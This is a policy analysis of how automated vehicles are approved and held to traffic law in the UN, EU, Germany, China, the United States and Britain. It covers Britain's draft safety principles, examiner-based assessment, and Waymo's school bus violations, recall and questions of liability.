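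Thirty days is a short time to review how a car handles a whole traffic code, but it's much better than finding out after approval. ETSC argued that an audit alone was not enough to check foreign rules, and that somebody should test the car on the roads of each country concerned, including whether it detects when it crosses the border. This would be expensive for a car approved in thirty countries, but it would cost less if authorities concentrated on the rules that differ, because shared rules, such as stopping at red lights, don't need to be tested again in each country.

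The same problem arises within the United States. The Alliance told NHTSA that traffic laws vary between states and towns and often require judgement, and that there is no practicable way to regulate a different software version in each place. AAMVA (2026), the motor vehicle administrators' association, instead asked for explicit compliance with every applicable local law, regular updates when rules change, and a way for local authorities to tell operators about things like school zones and roadworks.

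The Alliance's objection is stronger as a point about federal law than about engineering. One version of the software can use different rules in different places, just as a satnav uses different maps, and a robotaxi company usually operates in a limited number of cities. The Alliance itself thought that a safety management system should support the collection of new traffic rules. But a federal regulator can't easily turn thousands of local laws, some of them vague, into a standard "stated in objective terms".

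### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

The EU set approval rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers three uses: driving in a predefined area, driving on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking in a chosen car park. The regulation relies heavily on traffic scenarios with set parameters, but the Commission accepted that tests weren't enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers must therefore also submit documents showing that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. A 2026 amendment added technical specifications for automated parking in a separate annex, according to EUR-Lex.

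The EU's benchmark may be less demanding than the UN's. As adopted in 2022, the regulation defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". (Nolte and colleagues quote a version that says "competently and carefully driven", the wording they also give for UN Regulation No. 157.) A robotaxi could meet the 2022 definition by being no more dangerous than ordinary taxis. Waymo's crash figures would be good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of meeting the UN's benchmark.

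EU approval also doesn't settle whether a company may run a service, because member states can still regulate where and how safely fully automated vehicles operate. In Germany, a federal authority grants a vehicle's operating permit, and the authorities of the state concerned approve the area in which it will drive. Nolte and colleagues note that the German implementing regulation covers only test and operating permits for level 4 vehicles, not type approval.

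German law also brings driver rules into the vehicle requirements more directly than EU law does. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle's equipment must be able to follow the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If the car could continue only by breaking one, it must put itself into a safe state, normally by stopping. It can then suggest a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. Like the Metropolitan Police's suggestion that a human should make any decision to break a rule, this is of little use in an emergency.

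China's representative told GRVA in January that the country's national rules built on the draft UN GTR, adding further and more detailed provisions to suit its regulatory system. The resulting mandatory technical standard applies from July 2027. It includes standardised scenarios, so a manufacturer can find out in advance at least some of what its car will be tested on, as it can with brakes.

The United States voted for the GTR but can't simply copy it into federal safety standards, which must be objective. Under the *Chrysler* court's reading of that word, compliance can't depend on an official's opinion about whether a car drives like a careful person. The Alliance supported the vote but warned that the driver benchmark, the ban on causing collisions and the duty to obey traffic rules weren't objective enough for American law. It suggested splitting the GTR so that requirements testers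 can measure might become federal safety standards, while those on documents and reporting could go into ordinary regulations.

NHTSA is moving roughly in that direction. It plans a rulemaking on objective tests for automated driving (RIN 2127-AM99). In July it also began replacing its 2017 voluntary guidance one chapter at a time, as *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains. Possible chapters include safety cases and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions. The comment period is due to run until 31 July 2027, so the final version will probably not appear soon.

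| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | How they assess driving |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until late January 2027 | Careful and competent driver, mainly through a safety case |
| GTR No. 26 | Established, but needs national law | The same |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in 2026 | Scenarios and documents; risk compared with manual driving |
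| German law | In force | Ability to follow drivers' traffic rules, plus approval of the area |
| China's mandatory technical standard | Applies from July 2027 | Based on the draft GTR, with more detail and standardised scenarios |
| US federal rules | Objective tests planned | Self-certification, with no federal test of how an ADS drives in traffic |

### Assessors and judges

A technical service that decides whether a robotaxi drives like a careful person is doing something close to what a court does. The Alliance thought such reviews depended too much on the reviewer, and that an outside reviewer would only add another opinion. Consumer Reports was much more favorable to safety cases, but it too thought comparison with a hypothetical driver was insufficient without objective criteria. The complaint is probably valid, since carmakers and a consumer group both made it.

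An assessor also lacks some of what makes a judge's discretion tolerable. A court considers one past event, hears from both sides and usually gives reasons in public. An assessor has to predict millions of events, mainly from material the manufacturer has chosen, and much of the file will be commercially confidential. Cyclists who might object to the car's passing distance don't take part. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval based on one assessor's opinion can allow the car onto the roads of many other countries.

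The reply is that no list of tests could replace this judgement. Suppose a traffic scene has only ten features, such as the weather, the width of the road and the position of a cyclist, and each can take five values. That gives nearly 9.8 million combinations. At ten minutes per test, running them all on a single track would take about 186 years. A simulator is far faster, but someone still has to choose the features. If the regulator publishes a shorter list, manufacturers will make sure their cars do well on it, and a car may pass every test but still not cope with the untested scenes in between.

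This reply shows that fixed tests aren't enough on their own, but it isn't a reason to drop them. A regulator can require every car to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing, in rain and at night, and still ask for a safety case covering everything else. Such tests would also be popular. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human does, and another 20% somewhat supported it. China's scenarios, and NHTSA's tests if it issues them, could serve as a minimum, provided that manufacturers must still deal with dangers the tests don't cover.

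An independent reviewer can notice the missing scooter and has less reason than the manufacturer to overlook it, though the Alliance is right that independent review doesn't make a judgement objective. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, safety cases might become "unreviewed self-attestations". That risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. AAMVA proposed independent review and public summaries that leave out trade secrets. The summaries would also help with the other weakness, because a cycling group could read how much space a car leaves cyclists and argue that it isn't enough.

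Courts also have the advantage of accumulated decisions. "Due care" is less vague than it looks because judges have spent decades applying it. Approval authorities have no such record for automated driving, but they have begun to build something similar. A UN workshop on implementing the new rules, where countries and companies can compare their interpretations, first met on 15 October. Final drafts of amendments to the rules are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

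The new texts already contain criteria for whether a person who takes over from the ADS is "suitably engaged", including where the person is looking. In September, for example, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC made an early proposal to revise these criteria. The person could look at more than one area relevant to driving, but would also have to be physically in a position to operate the controls and show a proper response to the handover. Someone would still have to decide what a proper response is, but that question is narrower than whether the person was engaged.

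## How Great Britain decides whether a car drives well enough

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car will need authorisation as well as type approval before it can drive itself in Great Britain. Authorisation is a separate decision about whether the car can drive safely and legally with no human watching. The Act gives this decision to the Secretary of State for Transport, but the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which already grants type approvals, is due to act as the authorisation authority, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The government expects to bring the rest of the Act into force in late 2027.

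### The self-driving test

A car passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". A car travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The result depends on place and circumstances, so the same car could pass the test for motorways and fail it for town centres.

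Under the Act, a car travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it travels "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A traffic infraction is anything the car does, while the system is on, that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control.

A human driver must stop at every red light, and having stopped at the last 10,000 is no defence for driving through the next one. Under the Act's definition of "legally", authorisation instead depends on how likely the car is to drive through one. Suppose a system misses one red light in every 100,000. A car that meets 100 red lights a day would miss one about every three years, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars would miss about one a day. The Act doesn't specify whether the risk should be low per light, per car or per fleet. It also doesn't rank infractions, so an assessor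 has to decide how a missed red light compares with driving at 31 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Parliament could hardly have demanded zero risk of an infraction, since no engineer can promise that. The state also licenses human drivers knowing that most of them will eventually break a speed limit. The probability of an infraction matters only for authorisation, because each infraction by an authorised car can still lead to sanctions.

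Careless driving is an offence and therefore a traffic infraction, so an assessor has to estimate how often a car will drive worse than a careful and competent driver. A computer can count missed red lights in a simulation, but somebody has to judge each possible case of carelessness before anyone can count it.

### From three options to one benchmark

During their review, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission put forward three possible answers to the question of how safe an automated car should be:

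- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The average driver is the easiest of these options to measure because crash records cover all drivers, but that includes drunk and distracted ones. Read literally, the option about fault allows no crash that the car causes. It also doesn't address a car that drives badly but avoids crashes by luck. The careful and competent driver standard avoids both problems but can't be measured from crash statistics.

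Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In 2022 the Law Commissions left that choice to ministers and recommended that the law require them to publish a safety standard. The government of the day proposed holding automated vehicles to the behaviour expected of "competent and careful" human drivers. In the consultation that followed, 56% of respondents supported this benchmark and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher one, while others doubted that automated cars could meet it or that it would reduce collisions.

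Parliament adopted the benchmark as a minimum. Under the Act, the government must write a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

A fleet could meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose automated cars have 20% fewer crashes per mile, but are so convenient that people switch from trains and buses and total mileage rises by 30%. The number of crashes would then rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Whether road safety would be worse depends on whether it is measured by total crashes or by crashes per mile, which the Act doesn't specify either.

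### Ten draft principles

The Secretary of State can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The government's consultation paper of 17 June 2026 contains a draft. The draft sets the benchmark at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although it could have set a higher one, and lists ten principles. The table groups these by what an assessor would need to apply them.

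| What an assessor needs | Principles | Words that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly recordings and a rulebook | 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code; 9. Stay within design limits | "appropriate strategies" |
| Measurements and a chosen threshold | 2. Keep control; 4. Adapt to road and weather; 8. Interact safely with emergency services | "smoothly", "safe margins", "responding safely" |
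| A judgement about the driving | 3. Anticipate hazards; 5. Be predictable; 7. Interact safely with other road users | "contextually appropriate", "being considerate" |
| Data about groups of people | 6. Improve safety for all; 10. Take account of the territory | "disproportionate increase in risk", "sufficiently representative" |

Even the top row can't be applied purely mechanically, because traffic law includes the duty of due care. Principle 1 also covers the whole Highway Code, much of which is only advice for human drivers. The draft has no exception for a car that mounts an empty pavement to avoid a child. But ministers need only have "particular regard" to the principles, which means weighing them, so a car that broke one wouldn't automatically fail.

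Principle 6 is there because roads can become safer on average while becoming more dangerous for one group. Suppose a town has 80 injured car occupants and 20 injured cyclists a year. If automated cars cut the number of injured occupants to 50 but raised the number of injured cyclists to 25, total injuries would fall by a quarter while injuries to cyclists rose by a quarter. The draft would let an assessor object, though somebody would still have to decide whether five more injured cyclists were "disproportionate". In an earlier call for evidence, 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. However, the government's summary of responses lists no disability group among the 65 organisations that took part.

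Principle 10 comes closest to defining the benchmark. If a company compares its car with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That would rule out comparing a robotaxi only with the average American motorist, as Waymo's crash figures do. It also creates a practical problem, because excluding every driver who ever speeds might leave few drivers in the data.

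The principles are guidance on whether a car can travel autonomously and safely. The Act doesn't require the government to publish similar guidance on what risk of an infraction is "acceptably low", and the draft doesn't give a figure.

### Why the draft has no numerical target

Some people asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of them. The government declined to set one because there is too little British data, the human baseline is uncertain, and crash figures arrive too late.

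A small fleet would take years to show that it is at least as safe as careful human drivers. As a rough calculation, suppose 15 cars each drive 100 miles a day, and careful humans injure somebody once every million miles. The fleet would cover about 550,000 miles in a year. Careful humans would probably injure nobody over that distance, so a year without an injury would not show that the cars were as safe. To show that with 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive about 3 million miles without an injury, which would take about five and a half years.

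The baseline is uncertain because risk varies between types of road, official statistics omit some collisions, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. A national average would be more reliable, but it would be a poor comparison for a robotaxi that operates only in one city centre.

Timing is the strongest of the three reasons. Ministers have to decide before the cars are on the road in large numbers, and crash rates are known only afterwards. That is a reason not to use a target for authorisation, but the government could still set one for later, and the Act already requires an annual report on how authorised vehicles perform. Without a target, a future minister will find it easier to describe almost any result as satisfactory.

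The draft describes behaviour, which an assessor can observe before authorisation and an investigator can use after a crash. The government expects that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. This prediction is plausible, but a car could drive smoothly, considerately and predictably and still have a rare fault that kills somebody.

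### What 84 members of the public thought

The choice of behaviour also matched how people talk about driving. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) drew on six workshops with 84 people, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants described careful and competent driving through habits such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and rarely mentioned casualty rates.

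Participants disagreed about how many British motorists are careful and competent. Most drivers thought the majority were, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. In Stirling, one participant thought that half of all drivers qualified, and others wanted the benchmark to match or beat the top 5%. Another participant said of the standard, "There are 15 different opinions about what it means".

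Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed called careful and competent driving a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and afterwards 73% did. However, the facilitators had shown a graph that placed such driving well above the average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The result therefore shows support for a high benchmark more than for the phrase "careful and competent". The sample was too small and too carefully assembled to represent the country.

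The researchers concluded that the benchmark should mean "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government's consultation paper describes it as higher than the standard of the average driver, which is much weaker because a driver slightly better than average would meet it.

Thirty-five of the 84 said they would trust independent certification or audits most, 16 chose real crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They seemed to care more about who did the checking than about the benchmark. Several groups distrusted information from the companies.

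### Borrowing from driving examiners

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the driving test, already employs examiners to judge whether people drive well enough. An examiner watches the candidate drive and compares the driving with a set of competencies. DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking* relies on training and supervision to make examiners apply these competencies uniformly. A profession makes an open standard workable in much the same way, by keeping the wording fairly general while the people who apply it learn to agree.

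DVSA and the VCA have used the assessment framework for driving examiners to write a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The consultation paper doesn't list the competencies or any pass marks. It also leaves unclear whether "for driving examiners" means the framework that examiners use on learners or the one DVSA uses to choose examiners. This matters because a newly qualified driver and a future examiner are very different benchmarks. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a test in which would-be examiners drive for about 45 minutes on varied roads. For around five minutes, they must also talk through what they see, how they rank the risks and what they plan to do.

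The agencies intend to use the competencies first in pilots, which are services without a safety driver, and expect them to support authorisation later. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), assessors audit the company's procedures, review its safety case and carry out spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The competencies support these checks but don't replace them. Much of the rest of the assessment comes from the draft UN regulation.

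The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has reached a similar idea through automated lane keeping. It worked with the research organisation TNO on how to define and measure a "competent and careful human driver" (TNO, *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving*, 2024). According to the British consultation paper, RDW defines this as an existing driver skilled enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests. Assessors then compare the system's behaviour with categories taken from human driving standards. In *Towards Autonomous Driving* (2024), RDW adviser Mark Vroegop adds that other people must be able to recognise, understand and predict what an automated vehicle does.

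The Dutch definition has the advantage of referring to real people. If a company and an assessor disagree about how a careful driver would join a busy motorway, they can watch several successful applicants do it.

### What a short drive can reveal

A driving test is a very small sample of a car's driving. At an average of 20 mph, a 45-minute drive covers 15 miles. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average, the examiner has a 1.5% chance of seeing one. An examiner would need about 200 such drives to have a 95% chance. A regulator could run 200 drives, but it would need 200,000 to have the same chance of seeing a mistake that happens once every million miles.

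The same arithmetic applies to human learners, but the test works tolerably well for them because examiners know a lot about people and can therefore infer a lot from a few miles of driving. A learner who slows down beside an ice-cream van has almost certainly realised that a child might run out, and will probably slow down outside a school as well. The examiner doesn't need to check that the learner can recognise a person in a wheelchair.

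None of this is safe to assume about software. A system might slow down for the van because similar vans in its training data happened to appear in slow traffic, and then pass the school at full speed. Respondents to the call for evidence worried that sensors might fail to recognise small children, wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. They also warned that an automated system might be consistently wrong in certain situations, which 45 minutes of good driving in other situations wouldn't reveal.

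In other ways the sample is more informative for a machine. Software won't start driving recklessly to impress friends after the test, as a teenager might. A result for one car should also apply to every car with the same equipment and program in similar conditions, and the assessor can repeat a difficult junction hundreds of times. But the result may no longer hold after a software update. Operators in the pilot scheme must therefore notify the VCA before they make certain changes, although deciding which changes require another drive won't be easy.

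An automated car also can't easily give the talk-through that helps an assessor distinguish good judgement from luck. Engineers can inspect its logs, but they may not learn much from them about why the car acted as it did if a single AI model turns camera images into driving decisions. The government left explainability out of the draft principles because it thinks other parts of the rules can deal with it better. Some workshop participants wanted the car to tell its passengers what it had seen and what it was doing.

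An examiner's drive is therefore good evidence about everyday habits, such as following distance, hesitation at roundabouts and consideration for cyclists. Principles 3, 5 and 7 are mostly about these habits, which crash simulations often miss. The drive is poor evidence about rare failures, so an assessor has to rely on simulation, track tests and the safety case for those. A car that drives badly for 45 minutes should fail, but one that drives well still has to pass the rest of the assessment.

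### Too low, too vague or circular?

Many respondents to the call for evidence thought the benchmark was too low because a machine doesn't get tired or look at its phone. Some took the aim of matching a human as acceptance of the current number of deaths. One suggestion was that automated cars should beat the 1.6 seconds that courts reportedly consider a reasonable time for a human to perceive and respond to a hazard. At 30 mph, a car travels 21 metres in that time. A car whose software responded in half a second would travel less than 7 metres, and it would be odd to excuse a collision that those 14 metres would have prevented.

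The government replies that a higher benchmark has no agreed definition, would go beyond the UN rules and would delay cars that are already safer than average. The argument about delay depends on the period considered. Suppose cars meeting the current benchmark would prevent 50 injuries a year, and cars meeting a stricter one would prevent 75 but arrive two years later. After six years, each benchmark would have prevented 300 injuries, and from then on the stricter one would have prevented more.

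The choice needn't be permanent, though. The Act lets ministers revise the statement, and a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Starting with the lower benchmark and raising it after two years would be better than either option, provided the government did raise it. Companies with thousands of cars on the road would have good reason to resist the increase, so setting a date for the first review would make the government's promise to raise the benchmark more credible.

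The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. A few respondents pointed out that even the case law contains no absolute standard for careless driving. The ten principles help by breaking the problem into smaller parts, but a company still can't design a car to be "contextually appropriate". The behavioural competencies will have to supply most of the detail. If the government published them with examples of passes and failures, cyclists and rival companies could at least argue about the same criteria.

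The scheme may also be circular. A car is safe if it meets the benchmark of a careful and competent driver, defined as one who keeps "safe margins" and responds to hazards safely. It counts as legal if it rarely commits infractions, but driving worse than a careful and competent driver is itself an infraction.

The same could be said of the law for human drivers, but courts have given the phrase a meaning that the statute doesn't provide. Examiners do something similar when they pass or fail a candidate. The circularity is a real problem only if the company chooses the human drivers, makes the comparison and reports the result without any outside check. The Dutch definition avoids this because someone other than the carmaker selects the examiners.

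### The consultation and the pilots

ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which the transport technology industry association published on 10 September, calls the draft a "strong and sensible foundation". As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have published its response to the consultation or a final statement.

Pilot schemes don't have to wait for the statement, because they rely on other laws. A company needs a special order that exempts its vehicles from rules they can't follow, such as the ban on leaving a car unattended. The government must also list the vehicles as capable of safely driving themselves. To carry passengers in a taxi-like service, the company also needs a permit, and the local taxi licensing authority must consent. In London, that authority is Transport for London.

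The permit route opened in May, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use it (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The service is from Uber and Wayve, a British company whose driving system is based on end-to-end AI (Wayve, 2026). The service's cars have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial, and rides began on 3 September (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

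The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) treats trials with a safety driver separately from driverless pilots, so these rides don't show that the cars would pass the new assessment. Even a car that drives well may not get a permit in London. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discussed criteria for local consent that included congestion and accessibility as well as road danger. For now, passengers can ride through London in a car steered by Wayve's software, but the person behind the wheel still has the duty to drive with due care.

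## Who judges a breach when no human is driving

A driverless car can break a traffic law with no driver for the police to fine or disqualify. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The rule against this is among the most precise in traffic law, so nobody had to argue about what careful driving meant. The difficulty was deciding who should answer for the breaches and how to make the cars obey it.

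### The rule and the violations

Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a driver approaching a stopped school bus from either direction must stop if the bus is showing its signals. The driver may proceed only when the bus moves, the bus driver signals to go ahead, or the bus's signals are turned off. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. Drivers on a physically separate roadway are exempt, but a left-turn lane between the two directions doesn't count as separation. Georgia has a similar rule, and the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25* (2019) limits the exemption to roads divided by a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier.

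On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody supervising it pulled out of a side street in Atlanta and came to a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

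Austin's school district had video of many more. In a letter dated 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during school travel hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

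Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations. Even if that was true, it didn't address the district's complaint, because a motorist who illegally passes a school bus can't escape a fine by showing that other drivers do it more often.

### How a driving error became a vehicle defect

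NHTSA enforces vehicle rules, not Texas traffic law. Manufacturers must recall a vehicle if it fails a federal standard or has a defect that affects safety. No federal standard covers stopping for school buses, so NHTSA investigated the behaviour as a possible defect.

NHTSA explained its reasoning in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December. The agency was concerned that automated cars that don't follow school bus laws may increase the risk of a crash. It asked Waymo when a car was allowed to pass a stopped bus, what part remote staff played in the decision, and whether the company believed its approach complied with each applicable law. NHTSA therefore treated compliance with state traffic law as evidence about safety in a federal investigation. In an earlier email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka had asked whether Waymo would stop driving during school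 hours and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the fault to a conflict between staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

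In terms of defeasible rules, the software let a courtesy override a legal duty. Waymo's engineers hadn't decided that cars could pass school buses. The courtesy had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, until a change to the prediction method triggered it. A lawyer who had checked the courtesy and the duty separately might have approved both.

The repair reversed the priority, so that a car would no longer move out of the way when it should be waiting for a school bus. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, and its safety board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all in cars that Waymo owned and had already updated with the repair. It put the cause on public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

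Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault. Austin alone had counted 19 violations, so some either had another cause or didn't lead to a citation in Waymo's count.

Recalls have since become a regular way to deal with bad driving by robotaxis. Waymo (2026) recalled software over its behaviour around construction zones, and NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another recall because cars might slow for standing water and then drive into it.

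### After the recall

Another violation occurred on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. A left-turn lane separated them, so Texas law required the car to stop, and it did. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles without any reported automation also passed the bus.

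This failure was different from the one in the recall. The software had stopped correctly and sent a sensible question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Yet Texas law treats the ADS as the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged, and the citation goes to the owner or to the company authorised to run the service, not to the assistant. That seems fair, since Waymo chose to rely on one remote answer and could have required a second check.

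By mid-January, Austin's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA must be counting incidents beyond the much-quoted 19, because FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all of those to 14 November 2025 or earlier.

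Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is only mildly encouraging, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

### Who gets the penalty

Penalties written for individual drivers have little effect on a robotaxi company. If a Texas court imposed the $2,000 maximum fine for a repeat offence for each of the 24 Austin violations, the total would be $48,000. The court could also suspend a repeat offender's driving licence, but an ADS doesn't have one. Clint Crowe, a Georgia legislator who had co-sponsored tougher penalties for passing school buses, raised the same problem when he asked "Who is the operator?" in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally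 Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*.

Texas can take away a company's authorisation to run driverless services, a much heavier penalty than a fine. But the state must first find that a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company time to correct the problem. The state might not be able to make that finding about a car that passes a school bus at walking pace with its sensors working.

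In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Since 1 July 2026, under a 2024 statute, Assembly Bill 1777, officers in the state have been able to record an alleged violation in a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which controls the manufacturer's permit.

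The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on whether the DMV acts on it, for example by investigating a pattern or restricting where the fleet can drive. This is a sensible way to treat software, since 20 notices about the same junction probably have one cause. But if the DMV takes no action, the company faces a lighter consequence than a motorist who gets a parking ticket.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act separates the responsibilities of the person in the car from those of the company more completely. Once the relevant parts are in force, that person, called the user-in-charge, will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity doesn't cover duties such as having insurance, or driving after the person has taken over or should have. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator can act against the company that obtained the car's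 authorisation. It can order the company to correct the fault or compensate people for the harm, impose a financial penalty, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

These sanctions suit a fleet-wide fault better than a traffic fine does, because they can require software changes. They also give a great deal of discretion to one regulator, which will have approved the car and may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

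A draft revision of China's road traffic law would make the carmaker responsible while a Level 3 system is active. Shenzhen's 2022 rules instead penalised the driver, if there was one, for traffic violations. The draft seems fairer to someone whom the law has allowed to stop watching the road, but it makes responsibility depend on when the handover happens. If a car asks its driver to take over and runs a red light four seconds later, either the carmaker or the driver could be responsible, depending on whether the system still counts as active during those four seconds.

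### Criminal liability

Notices and financial penalties may be enough when nobody gets hurt. If a car kills someone, prosecutors will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. The criminal law scholars Sabine Gless and Katalin Ligeti argue in *Regulating Driving Automation in the European Union* (2024) that the EU's technical rules do not address this question. The EU can approve an automated driving system for all its member states, but each state decides who may be criminally liable when that system kills someone.

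France and Germany assign criminal responsibility differently. A French ordinance of 2021 relieves the driver of criminal responsibility while an ADS is driving as intended, and allows the manufacturer to be prosecuted if it causes death or injury through its fault. In Germany, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over. German criminal law applies only to individuals, although companies can face administrative fines. A prosecutor who blamed the manufacturer for a death would therefore have to find a particular engineer or manager whose carelessness caused it.

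That would be difficult in a case like Waymo's. One team may have programmed the courtesy towards buses and another may have changed the prediction method much later, and neither may have had reason to expect the result. The easiest person to identify would be someone like the assistant in Michigan, who had the least influence over the design.

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road, so the charge wasn't unreasonable, but it left the company's engineering decisions outside the criminal case.

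British law will deal with part of this problem by making it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or to give it false or misleading safety information. A more serious offence will apply if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. These offences punish dishonesty, which is easier to attribute than a programming mistake. A company that honestly submits a bad design would commit neither offence.

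### One crash judged both ways

Civil courts decide who pays for an injury, and the choice of legal claim can affect their decision. They consider whether the car's design was defective in a product liability claim and whether the driving was careful in a negligence claim.

On 23 January 2026, during drop-off near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo said publicly that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

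Like Waymo's NIEON tests, this comparison starts at the emergency, with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph, so it leaves out the effect of a slower approach. Braking equally hard over the same distance always cuts the square of the speed by the same amount. Here the speed fell from 17 to 6 mph, so its square fell by 253, which is the square of 15.9. If the car had been travelling below about 16 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child.

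Suppose the child's family sued. The two claims would proceed roughly as follows.

| | Product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the family must show | A reasonable alternative design would have made the car safer | A careful driver would have approached more slowly |
| Main evidence | Software, test records and expert witnesses | Video, speed and the layout of the street |
| Waymo's likely reply | Slower driving past every parked car would cause too much delay for the injuries it prevented | 17 mph was already cautious, and nobody could have seen the child |

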